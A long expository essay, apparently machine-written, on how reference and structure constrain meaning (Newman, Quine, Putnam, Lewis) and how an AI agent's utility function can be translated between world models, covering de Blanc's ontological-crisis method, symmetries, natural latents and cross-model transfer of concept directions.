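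A defender of Russell might count only real relations, not arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman answers that real relations are too easy to find once the objects have names. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is a real one because it states what the pairs have in common.

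The defender could then insist that only important relations count. But on this view we know only which things the relations join, so we can't compare their importance. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that we must understand at least one relation directly, such as closeness in space and time. Russell would then need to explain, he added, why we can't know other non-structural facts directly too.

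The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes how William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985. They directed it at a way of restating a scientific theory that replaces each theoretical term with "there is some property or relation such that". The restated theory is true whenever the original is consistent, its observable predictions are true, and the world contains enough things.

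Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi replied that some predicates, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things. If we keep the ordinary meaning of "extended", a claim about which unobservable things are extended can be false. Demopoulos maintained that the objection still applies. Melia and Saatsi did at least supply what Newman asked for, a relation or property that we understand independently of the structure.

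### Quine's proxy functions

Quine started from a complete language instead of an unknown relation. He used a proxy function, which gives every object exactly one stand-in, with no two objects sharing one. He then reinterpreted every name as referring to the stand-in for its original object, and every predicate as true of the stand-ins for the things it used to be true of.

In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) uses a function that maps London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. The table adds the relation "orbits" to his example.

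| Expression | Ordinary meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Mount Everest |
| "Mount Everest" | Mount Everest | the moon |
| "the moon" | the moon | London |
| "x is foggy" | x is foggy | x is the stand-in for something foggy |
| "x orbits y" | x orbits y | the thing x stands in for orbits the thing y stands in for |

"London is foggy" is now about Mount Everest, and it is true exactly when London is foggy. "The moon orbits the Earth" is now about London and the Earth, and it is still true because London stands in for the moon and the Earth for itself. The same holds for every sentence built from such parts with "and", "not", "some" and "every", since the two changes always cancel.

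Quine's argument from this, as Reynolds reconstructs it, is as follows.

1. All evidence about what words refer to is evidence about how to translate sentences. It consists of the circumstances in which speakers accept or reject a sentence and of the logical links between sentences.
2. The reinterpretation leaves all this evidence as it was.
3. So no evidence favours the ordinary reference of "London" over the new one. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

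Reynolds disputes the second premise. Someone who saw fog in London but received good evidence that Mount Everest had never existed would accept "London is foggy" and reject "Mount Everest is the stand-in for something foggy". Making London its own stand-in if Mount Everest doesn't exist would avoid this problem, but people would still draw conclusions from the second sentence that they would not draw from the first, such as that something is a stand-in.

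This second mismatch shows that the two translations do not fit Quine's evidence equally well, which leaves his conclusion unsupported. The two changes still cancel, and the mismatch doesn't show that the new references are wrong, because it would occur even if every object were its own stand-in, as Reynolds acknowledges.

In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis uses Quine's views to defend Russell. He argues that Newman failed to show that structural knowledge is uninformative, and that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for. This makes Russell's position less embarrassing, but structure still does not determine reference.

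### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam used the same construction against a different view, which he called metaphysical realism. He turned against this view in 1976, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the change as an apparent major shift, since he had earlier defended the objectivity of reference. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, calls metaphysical realism "external realism". It holds that the world consists largely of objects that do not depend on our minds or theories, that truth is a correspondence between words and those objects, and that even an ideal theory might be radically false.

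Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument.

1. The only thing that connects our words to the world is our intention that our whole theory should come out true.
2. If the world has enough things in it, any consistent theory comes out true under countless interpretations.
3. So the theory cannot be false, except perhaps about how many things there are, and its words have no determinate reference.

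Lewis points out that the second premise needs no deep theorem of logic, although Putnam gave one a prominent place. One only has to take an interpretation that makes the theory true and swap the objects, as with London and the moon. Lewis also credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

Putnam showed that a realist cannot separate the interpretations by considering what would have been true if the world had been different. He did this by giving "cat" and "mat" new meanings that vary with the facts.

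| Situation | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The meanings in the first two columns are bizarre, but they make "A cat is on a mat" true in exactly the same situations as its ordinary meaning does. In the actual world, where there are cherries on trees, "cat" would refer to cherries.

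Button stresses that Putnam considered it incoherent to conclude that we never know what we are talking about, and that he used this result to refute external realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma in which realists must accept one of two supposedly absurd claims, either that an ideal theory could be false or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Lewis also rejects the conclusion, but he does so by rejecting the argument's first premise.

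### Permutations that always exist and symmetries that may not

Let f be any permutation of the objects, and let R be a relation such as "orbits". Quine and Putnam replace R with a new relation R*, defined by

R*(f(x), f(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds.

Such a relation exists for every permutation, but a permutation is a symmetry only if R* and R are the same relation. The permutation of London, Mount Everest and the moon is not a symmetry, because London does not orbit the Earth.

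When four concepts form a rectangle and a fifth lies one unit from a corner, all 120 permutations of the concepts keep every sentence true if we may reinterpret "distance" along with the names, but only the identity does if "distance" keeps its meaning. Quine's and Putnam's constructions also work in a world without symmetry, so they are not evidence that several translations preserve a particular set of distances. They concern the prior question of what gives "distance" its meaning.

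Newman's objection also depends on leaving the relation unspecified. He says that claims about structure matter when they concern "a given, definite, relation". If we specify that the relation is acquaintance, for example, then finding that four people form a ring is a substantive discovery. We still can't tell from the ring alone which person is which, because a ring of four has eight symmetries.

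### Telling i from −i

Philosophers of mathematics have debated a case in which the relations are fixed and a symmetry remains. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i. Complex conjugation swaps them, so that 3 + 2i becomes 3 − 2i, and leaves every real number in place. It also preserves addition and multiplication. For example,

(1 + 2i)(3 + i) = 1 + 7i becomes (1 − 2i)(3 − i) = 1 − 7i,

which is also true. Two mathematicians could use the letter i for different roots and never disagree about any equation. By contrast, swapping 2 and 3 among the whole numbers turns 1 + 1 = 2 into 1 + 1 = 3, which is false unless we also reinterpret "+".

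This is a problem for structuralism, the view that mathematical objects are only positions in a structure. John Burgess raised it in a 1999 review of a book by Stewart Shapiro, and Jukka Keränen developed it in 2001. If positions with the same structural properties are identical, then i equals −i, which is false. If something non-structural distinguishes i from −i, then mathematical objects are more than positions.

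James Ladyman replied that a relation can distinguish two things even when no property does. For example, i and −i add up to zero, but neither number added to itself gives zero, so they must be two numbers. This argument does not work for a graph with two points and no lines, where the only relation available is being different.

Shapiro thought we don't need to explain why the two square roots of −1 are distinct, beyond noting that the theory of complex numbers entails that there are two. He compared the letter i to the x in "let x be one of the roots", which we can use in a proof without singling out either root.

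Ladyman's relation is symmetric, so it establishes that there are two square roots of −1 but doesn't determine which one "i" names. Shapiro accepts that nothing determines this, and this does no harm to mathematics. The same indeterminacy would be harder to accept between two things that we had to treat differently.

### Causes as a constraint on reference

The most popular answer to Putnam is that "London" refers to London because London, not Mount Everest, starts the causal chain that leads to our use of the word. Putnam himself had argued that such connections matter. In *Reason, truth and history* (1981), he imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The track does not depict Churchill, since the ant did not intend to depict him, so similarity is not sufficient for reference. It is not necessary either, because the printed name "Winston Churchill"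 looks nothing like the man.

Putnam nevertheless denied that realists can use causes to fix reference. He argued that the causal theory consists of sentences, so we can add it to our total theory and reinterpret it with the rest. "The word 'London' refers to the thing that causes us to use it" remains true if "refers" and "causes" also get new meanings.

Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. The constraint is that the thing we refer to must actually cause our use of the word, not just that the sentence about causes must come out true under some interpretation. Mount Everest does not cause our use of "London", so the constraint rules it out as the referent.

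The sceptic can ask what "cause" refers to in this reply, and repeat the question after every further answer. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, accepts that the realist cannot win this exchange but may still be right. Reynolds adds that anyone who wants to persuade us to give up ordinary reference must start from premises we accept. The sceptic may be able to avoid our objections by reinterpreting them, but that gives us no reason to change our minds.

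This seems a good answer to the charge that every constraint is only more theory, but it doesn't show that the causal theory is correct. Nineteenth-century physicists used "ether" for a medium that carried light. If the word referred to whatever caused the phenomena they were explaining, it may have referred to the electromagnetic field. Larry Laudan objected that this makes successful reference trivial, because there is always some cause to refer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on structural realism, the causal theory would also let us say that Aristotle was referring to motion in curved spacetime when he discussed how objects naturally move.

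Lewis thinks the causal theory often works but sometimes gives the wrong answer. He prefers to include causes in the descriptions we associate with a word. But descriptions can be reinterpreted, so he needs a constraint from outside them.

### Natural properties

Lewis, developing a proposal by G. H. Merrill, argues that the constraint comes from the things we refer to. Some classes, such as the class of things with a certain electric charge, reflect real similarities, while most possible classes are arbitrary collections. The more natural a class is, the more eligible it is as the meaning of a word. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving its words eligible meanings.

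Naturalness comes in degrees, because otherwise only the basic terms of physics would have eligible meanings. Lewis counts silver things as more natural than metal things, and metal things as more natural than green things. Cats and pencils are further from fundamental physics, but defining them in physical terms takes a much shorter chain of definitions than defining a random class would. In Putnam's example, an interpretation on which "cat" means cherries in some situations and cats in others is less eligible than the ordinary one because its classes are less natural.

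Lewis's theory does not remove all indeterminacy. Quine had suggested that a word we translate as "rabbit" might refer to brief stages of rabbits or to their undetached parts. Lewis concedes that these are at most slightly less eligible as referents than rabbits are.

The larger difficulty is whether the world contains such a ranking. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and it is close to the basic quality of importance that Newman had dismissed as absurd. Lewis replies that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value should accept the ranking. But the success of physics does not explain why natural properties should be easier to refer to. Lewis's main reason for thinking so is that reference is plainly not as indeterminate as Putnam's argument implies, so some constraint must exist.

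Natural properties cannot determine which of two interpretations is correct if the interpretations differ by a symmetry. For example, addition and multiplication are the same relations whichever root of −1 we call i, so both interpretations are equally natural. Causal contact can sometimes determine what a word refers to. A person who has met only one of two identical twins can refer to that twin by name, because swapping the twins changes which one the person has met. Numbers do not cause anything, so causal contact could not attach i to one root rather than the other.

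## How a utility function is translated, and when symmetry matters

When an agent replaces its model of the world, it usually keeps the same sensors and available actions. The old and new models therefore have these in common as well as their internal structure. They help match the models, just as meeting one of two twins lets you match a name to that twin. De Blanc used these shared sensors and actions to construct φ, the map that translates a goal from the old model to the new one.

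### Two models that predict each other

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent makes a move, the world enters a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probability depends only on that state. For each move x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of going from one state to another. A matrix A holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

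The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, because a new state may have no single counterpart. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is the average

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum runs over all old states o. De Blanc wants φ to be an isomorphism if the two models are isomorphic, and nearly one if they are nearly isomorphic. The structure that an isomorphism has to preserve here consists of the transitions and sensor readings, not distances.

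To find φ, he adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse) and asks each model to predict the other. Suppose we want to use the old model to predict the result of a move in the new one. We translate the current state with φ, make the move in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Sensor readings are the same in both models and don't need translating back, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The best pair of maps minimises

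Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over all moves. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution p with an approximation q by adding up p log(p/q). De Blanc adds up the divergences for all columns of the matrices. An isomorphism scores 0, the lowest possible value.

(The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ instead of A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead of A₁φ⁻¹. This must be a slip, because φ⁻¹ applies to states and A₀φ gives sensor readings. The paper's prose has the version used here.)

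### The corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into a wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. It found several local optima. This result is the best of ten runs, with the utilities rounded to one decimal place.

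| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square, according to φ | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Goal: stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal: stand on old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal: go as far right as possible (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The original goal stays the same, because the sensors identify both ends. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, although he thinks one could just about argue for standing one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The other two goals are variations on his example. The goal of standing on the second square becomes one that assigns full utility to the new second square and about half to the third.

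The even split comes from the criterion. If φ sent the middle square entirely to old square 2, the old model would predict that one step left from the middle reaches the end of the corridor. The lowest possible score would then be about 7.3, compared with 6.8 for an even split. Since the corridor is left-right symmetric apart from its labels, the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is probably an artifact of the search.

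Even this translation predicts poorly. Suppose the agent is on the new middle square and moves right, which takes it to square 4. The prediction made through the old model is square 5 with probability 0.50, square 4 with probability 0.36 and square 3 with probability 0.14. The old corridor is one step shorter, so moves in the two models cannot always match. The translation still preserves the right-end goal because that goal depends only on the states that φ translates cleanly.

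### Objections to the criterion

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that the problem involves so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if we swap p and q.

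The divergence's asymmetry has a limited effect, because the criterion includes predictions in both directions, so exchanging the old and new models leaves the total unchanged. The choice of divergence still affects the answer. This one is infinite whenever the approximation assigns zero probability to something that can happen, so blurred translations score better than sharp ones that are occasionally wrong.

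*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) uses a symmetric measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, to learn a translation between two laboratories' causal models of the same system, one more detailed than the other. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the simpler model. Zennaro and colleagues search for the translation that minimises the disagreement between these two answers, and they used it to relate battery experiments from laboratories in France and the UK. People must specify in advance which variables correspond, and the method learns only how their values match.

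The original goal never covered the middle square, so giving it half marks, or any other number, is a decision about values. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent meant to make diamonds, which it defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, still counts. De Blanc's criterion would produce a number for such a case, but the number would reflect how well the models predict each other, not what the designers wanted.

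### A corridor with indistinguishable ends

Now suppose the sensors report only "end" or "middle", and we don't know which move in the new model corresponds to "left". Reflecting the corridor and swapping the two moves then preserves every transition and sensor reading, so φ and its mirror image have the same score. As with the mirrored faces, a search could return either one, so the goal of standing at the right end could translate to standing at either end.

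Keeping either set of labels restores uniqueness. In a corridor of four squares, the argument is short.

- If the sensors distinguish the two ends, a symmetry has to keep both ends in place. The number of steps from the left end then identifies every other square.
- If we know which move is "right", only one square stays the same under that move, namely the right end. A symmetry has to keep it in place. Only one other square leads to it in one step, so that square stays in place too, and so on down the corridor.

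De Blanc keeps the labels of both moves and sensor readings because they belong to the agent's body. These labels may be missing when the two models belong to different agents, or when someone gives the agent new motors, which he leaves to later work.

Researchers who study Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, moves, transition probabilities and rewards, often exchange the labels of moves. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto describe a square grid with a goal in one corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so a move east from one square has the same effect as a move north from its mirror image. Treating each mirrored pair as one state gives a smaller problem with the same solution. This simplification is impossible if "east" always has to correspond to "east".

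Ravindran and Barto merge states only if their rewards also match. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses the same condition and gives the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, where leaning left is as bad as leaning right. These symmetries cannot change the goal, because the definition requires them to preserve it. But in de Blanc's problem the new model has no rewards until we translate the goal, so we have to find the symmetries of the world model alone and then check whether they preserve the goal.

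### Which goals survive

As shown earlier, if φ is one isomorphism from the new model to the old one, every other has the form S∘φ, where S is a symmetry of the old model. The two translated utility functions are U∘φ and U∘S∘φ. Since φ reaches every old state, they agree on all new states exactly when

U(S(x)) = U(x) for every old state x.

All translations therefore agree on U exactly when U gives each state the same value as any state a symmetry maps it to. If the identity is the only symmetry, every utility function meets this condition. A unique translation is sufficient to translate a utility function correctly if the true correspondence is an isomorphism, but it isn't necessary.

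In the corridor with indistinguishable ends, the goal "stand at the right end" fails the condition, while "stand at either end" meets it. A utility function on four squares assigns a number to each square, and reflection leaves it unchanged if the first number equals the fourth and the second equals the third.

The more symmetric a set of concepts is, the fewer goals about them have a unique translation. If the twelve months were perfectly symmetric, shifting the year could take any month to any other, so a preference for June over May would have no unique translation. A goal about how months are related still could have one. For example, holding two meetings a month apart means the same thing under every shift and under a reversal of the year.

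Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change an agent's choices, but allowing for these changes doesn't weaken the condition in a finite model. A symmetry only rearranges the states, so the highest and lowest utilities stay the same. The multiplier must therefore be 1 and the constant 0, unless U is the same everywhere.

But two translations can assign different utilities and still lead to the same actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for agents that learn a reward function from data. Many reward functions may fit the data equally well, and they point out that this is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended application. Suppose a goal depends on which of two identical lamps is lit, and the agent can't reach either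 switch. The translations differ on which lamp matters, but the difference doesn't affect any of the agent's choices. The ambiguity becomes harmful if the agent later gains access to the switches.

To use the condition, we need to know the old model's symmetries. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the symmetries of a Markov decision process is exactly as hard as testing graph isomorphism, which means testing whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels. Standard software for that test performs well on average, so finding the symmetries is realistic for a model that we can write out state by state.

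### A robot that runs backwards

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) ran into both cases with simulated robots in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*. Their learner watches one demonstration by an expert with a different body and receives no reward for the task itself. Instead, it is rewarded for making the distances between its own states and actions match those between the expert's, in the Gromov-Wasserstein sense. A cart balancing a pole, whose state is described by five numbers, learned to swing the pole up by imitating a pendulum whose state is described by three.

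The researchers prove that if the two worlds are isometric and have matching rewards, the best match is isometric to an optimal behaviour, though it need not be optimal itself. In one experiment, the learner's maze was a mirror image of the expert's. Every behaviour with the right pattern of distances reached the goal in that maze, so the learner succeeded. In another, a simulated walker imitated a running cheetah. The task was to run forwards, but the walker ran forwards or backwards depending on the random start, because running backwards preserves the distances just as well.

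Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method from several random starts to find an optimal behaviour. This works if someone can recognise the right behaviour, which requires knowing which way is forwards. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions using known pairs instead when some are available.

Shared tasks can also provide the missing information. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) considers two agents that have demonstrated the same tasks, but whose demonstrations are not matched moment by moment. Each task allows a set of translations, and the true translation must be in all of these sets, so more tasks usually leave fewer candidates.

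In the ambiguous corridor, demonstrations of walking to the left end in both models would rule out the reflection, and so also settle how to translate a goal at the right end. Any number of demonstrations of walking to the nearer end would not help. In general, a known goal V eliminates every symmetry that changes V, and the translation of a new goal U is then unambiguous if the remaining symmetries leave U unchanged.

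### Weighing candidate translations

When several translations remain and disagree about the goal, an agent can give each candidate φᵢ a probability wᵢ of being right and maximise the average

Σ wᵢ (U∘φᵢ)(s).

Utilities can be averaged across the candidate translations because every candidate carries over the same utility function, so the scale is the same. Averaging utilities from different sources is often a problem because their scales may differ. In the ambiguous corridor, both ends get a utility of 0.5, so the agent walks to the nearer one and chooses the correct end half the time.

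If the symmetry is only approximate, observations can shift the weights. Suppose that, in the old model, a step right succeeds 90% of the time and a step left 80%, perhaps because the floor slopes. The new model has two unlabelled moves, a and b. The agent starts at the end that move a leads away from and counts how often the sensor reading changes to "middle", which shows that the move succeeded. Each success is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if a is "right" as it is if a is "left", and each failure is half as likely. Starting from equal weights, nine successes in ten tries raise the probability that a is "right" to only 59%, but ninety in a hundred raise it to 97.5%. If the two success rates were equal, the probability would stay at 50% however many times the agent tried.

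Ravindran and Barto, in *Relativized Options*, used the same kind of updating to choose between candidate transformations. Their agent knew how to collect an object in one room and had to apply this to similar rooms that were rotated or mirrored, with eight candidates for each room. It updated the weights after every step and always acted on the most probable candidate instead of averaging over them. A wrong guess lost it only a little time. In one room, the right candidate had a probability of 1.0 by the tenth update. In a harder game, with 40 candidates and no room that matched the original exactly, the researchers had to modify the updating rule, but it still performed adequately.

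Averaging matters more when a mistake is costly. Suppose the right end of the corridor is worth 1, the left end has a stairwell worth −100, and the squares between are worth 0. With a probability of 97.5%, the end that is probably the right one has an average utility of

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × (−100) = −1.5,

so the agent stays in the middle. It needs a probability above 99% before going to that end, which takes about 130 tries at the same success rate. An agent that acted on the single most probable translation would have set off after the first successful step.

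If U differs only slightly between states that a symmetry exchanges, choosing the wrong translation does little harm. Suppose the utilities that two isomorphisms assign to any state differ by at most η. An agent that follows the wrong one overrates its chosen plan by at most η and underrates the best plan by at most η, so it loses at most 2η in utility compared with the best plan.

Errors in the transitions are harder to bound. Ravindran and Barto prove a limit on the loss from treating approximately symmetric states as identical, for an agent that multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. Suppose the rewards match and range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9, and two merged moves succeed 90% and 80% of the time, so their average is off by 5 percentage points for each. The limit is then a loss of 9 out of a maximum possible total of 10, which guarantees little, though the true loss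 may well be far smaller.

The article on diamonds rejects averaging as a general policy and recommends that the agent ask its programmers about ambiguous matches, especially if different candidates require different strategies. In the corridor with a tie, asking is worth up to 0.5, since it replaces an even chance of success with certainty. In the version with the stairwell, asking would let the agent collect the reward instead of waiting in the middle. But the article also notes that the agent has to find its programmers in the new model, and its old definition of a programmer may itself need translating.

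If the programmers reply "the right end", the agent cannot use the answer, because it cannot translate "right". They would have to provide a known pair, for example by carrying the robot to the end they mean.

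## The argument from convergence to the transfer of values

A robot in a symmetric corridor can't tell which end is the left and which is the right until someone shows it. The real world has much more structure than a corridor, so some researchers hope that a goal could transfer from one model to another, or from people to a machine, with few or no labelled examples. The argument has four premises.

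1. Capable models converge on similar arrangements of concepts.
2. The shared arrangement determines how to match one model's concepts with another's.
3. A practical method can find this match with few known pairs or none.
4. The concepts that our goals depend on are among those it matches.

If all four are true, we can write a utility function in terms of one model and carry it to another.

Huh and colleagues proposed the argument's first premise, and Jha and colleagues defend a version of the third for text encoders. When vec2vec appeared, some readers hoped that a shared structure would help people interpret and monitor language models. For example, if a concept is preserved when translated into one model's representations and back, but not when translated into another's and back, the second model may lack that concept.

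Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, argue that minds in the same environment converge on similar concepts by default, an idea often called natural abstraction. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. On the fourth premise, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, say that language models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment".

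### From convergence to a translation

The main objection to the first premise is that models may agree only on broad categories, or on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. That dispute is unresolved, but most of it concerns comparisons between vision models and language models. Models of the same kind agree much more closely. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests a demanding case, in which each language model learned a single language from separate text. The models' representations of parallel sentences could still be aligned, and the alignment improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. This partly answers some readers' doubt about vec2vec, that embeddings of English passages might match because of word frequencies rather than meaning.

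The second premise fails if the concepts have a symmetry. Defenders can reply that exact symmetries are rare, and that a symmetry does no harm when the goal gives equal value to the states it exchanges. But when two models disagree systematically, the best-fitting match can be unique and still wrong, as in most of the worst failures that Yin and colleagues examined.

The third premise holds for some text encoders. Without pairs, GeoWarP matched these almost perfectly, but it matched images with captions only roughly. The premise hardly matters for two language models, because anyone can give both models the same sentences and get as many pairs as they like. It matters more for translating between a person and a machine, since we can't read off the vector a person assigns to a sentence.

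The fourth premise needs closer attention because a translation can be almost entirely accurate and still lose the one distinction a goal depends on.

### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when a concept is certain to have a counterpart. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, which they infer but do not observe. Alice's might be the temperature. The theorem has three conditions.

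- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is nearly one, because we can estimate it precisely from any one region, and once we know it, the details of distant regions are unrelated. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

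If Alice's variable is natural, we can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so the two observations share that information. By mediation, Bob's variable contains everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Bob's variable determines Alice's whichever mediating variable he uses. He could use X₁ itself, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ and therefore satisfies redundancy.

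The theorem also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

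This result is stronger than anything a similarity score provides, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already know which observation is which. That shared knowledge takes the place of known pairs, as the sensors did in de Blanc's corridor. We can translate a value of Bob's variable by using his model to simulate X₁ and then working out Alice's variable from the result, but two sets of unlabelled vectors have no shared observations to link them in this way.

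The guarantee also applies only to natural latents, and many of the concepts we value may not be natural latents. For example, one private conversation may be the only evidence in a hospital of whether a patient freely agreed to an operation, in which case the concept fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and that agents would still have to find out which words refer to them.

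A small average uncertainty can also hide rare but serious errors. If a translated concept is wrong at random in one case in a thousand, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits, a tenth of the bound in the coin example, but the errors could include every death cap in a large collection of mushrooms.

### Carrying a concept's direction between models

Experiments on language models test the fourth premise more directly. Researchers find a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a concept, for example by subtracting the model's average vector for sad texts from its average vector for happy texts. They can use the direction as a probe to measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, or add it to the internal state to steer the model's output towards the concept.

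In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved such directions between three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's, using pairs of vectors that the two models produced for the same sentences. The table averages their results over the three receiving models.

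| Concept and measure | No steering | Model's own direction | Translated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, scored 0–10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Fear, scored 0–10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Fairness, measured by use of gendered terms (lower is fairer) | 78% | 47% | 51% |

The translated directions worked about as well as the models' own directions. A map fitted on texts about one concept also worked for others, which suggests that it captured something general about the two models. But the researchers chose the steering strength for these three concepts by hand, so the slightly higher scores for translated directions don't show that they are better. The fairness test counted words such as "women" and "female", so it measured very little of what people mean by fairness.

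Other studies moved directions between models of different sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map on the vectors of tokens that both models share, then steered a Llama model with eight billion parameters using directions from smaller models. The transferred directions usually had effects similar to those of the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also used small models to steer larger ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes and steering directions between models from the same family, but sparse autoencoder features needed further training before they worked in the other model.

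Steering harder usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison should hold side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this by measuring how much each steering intervention changed a model's predictions on unrelated sentences. They used three models from different families and two concepts, truthfulness (true and false answers to questions) and sentiment (positive and negative reviews). They fitted linear maps between pairs of models on 12,800 neutral texts that both models had read, without concept labels.

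| Use of the translated direction | Performance kept, compared with the receiving model's own direction |
|---|---|
| Probing | 81–91% of the accuracy above chance |
| Steering | 44–93% of the effect |

A utility function scores states, so it moves between models in the way a probe does. Suppose the old goal is ⟨w, x⟩ and a matrix M takes each new vector y to an old one. Then

⟨w, My⟩ = ⟨Mᵀw, y⟩,

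so the translated goal is the direction Mᵀw. A steering direction moves the other way, through a map from the old model to the new one. If M is a rotation, the two methods give the same direction, but for other linear maps they generally do not. The probing results are therefore the more relevant ones here, and they are also the more encouraging.

Translated probes were still less accurate than a model's own probe, which gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it in 96–98% of comparisons. They kept 81–91% of the accuracy above chance, which implies that they were right in roughly 87–94% of comparisons and made about three times as many errors. The maps were also less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, where they explained only 13–47% of the variation in the receiving model's vectors, compared with 48–70% on neutral text.

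Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied language models and other kinds of models. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on some of the words and tested it on others. Between language models of different families, the rotation reproduced the side effects of steering 92% as well as the best linear map did.

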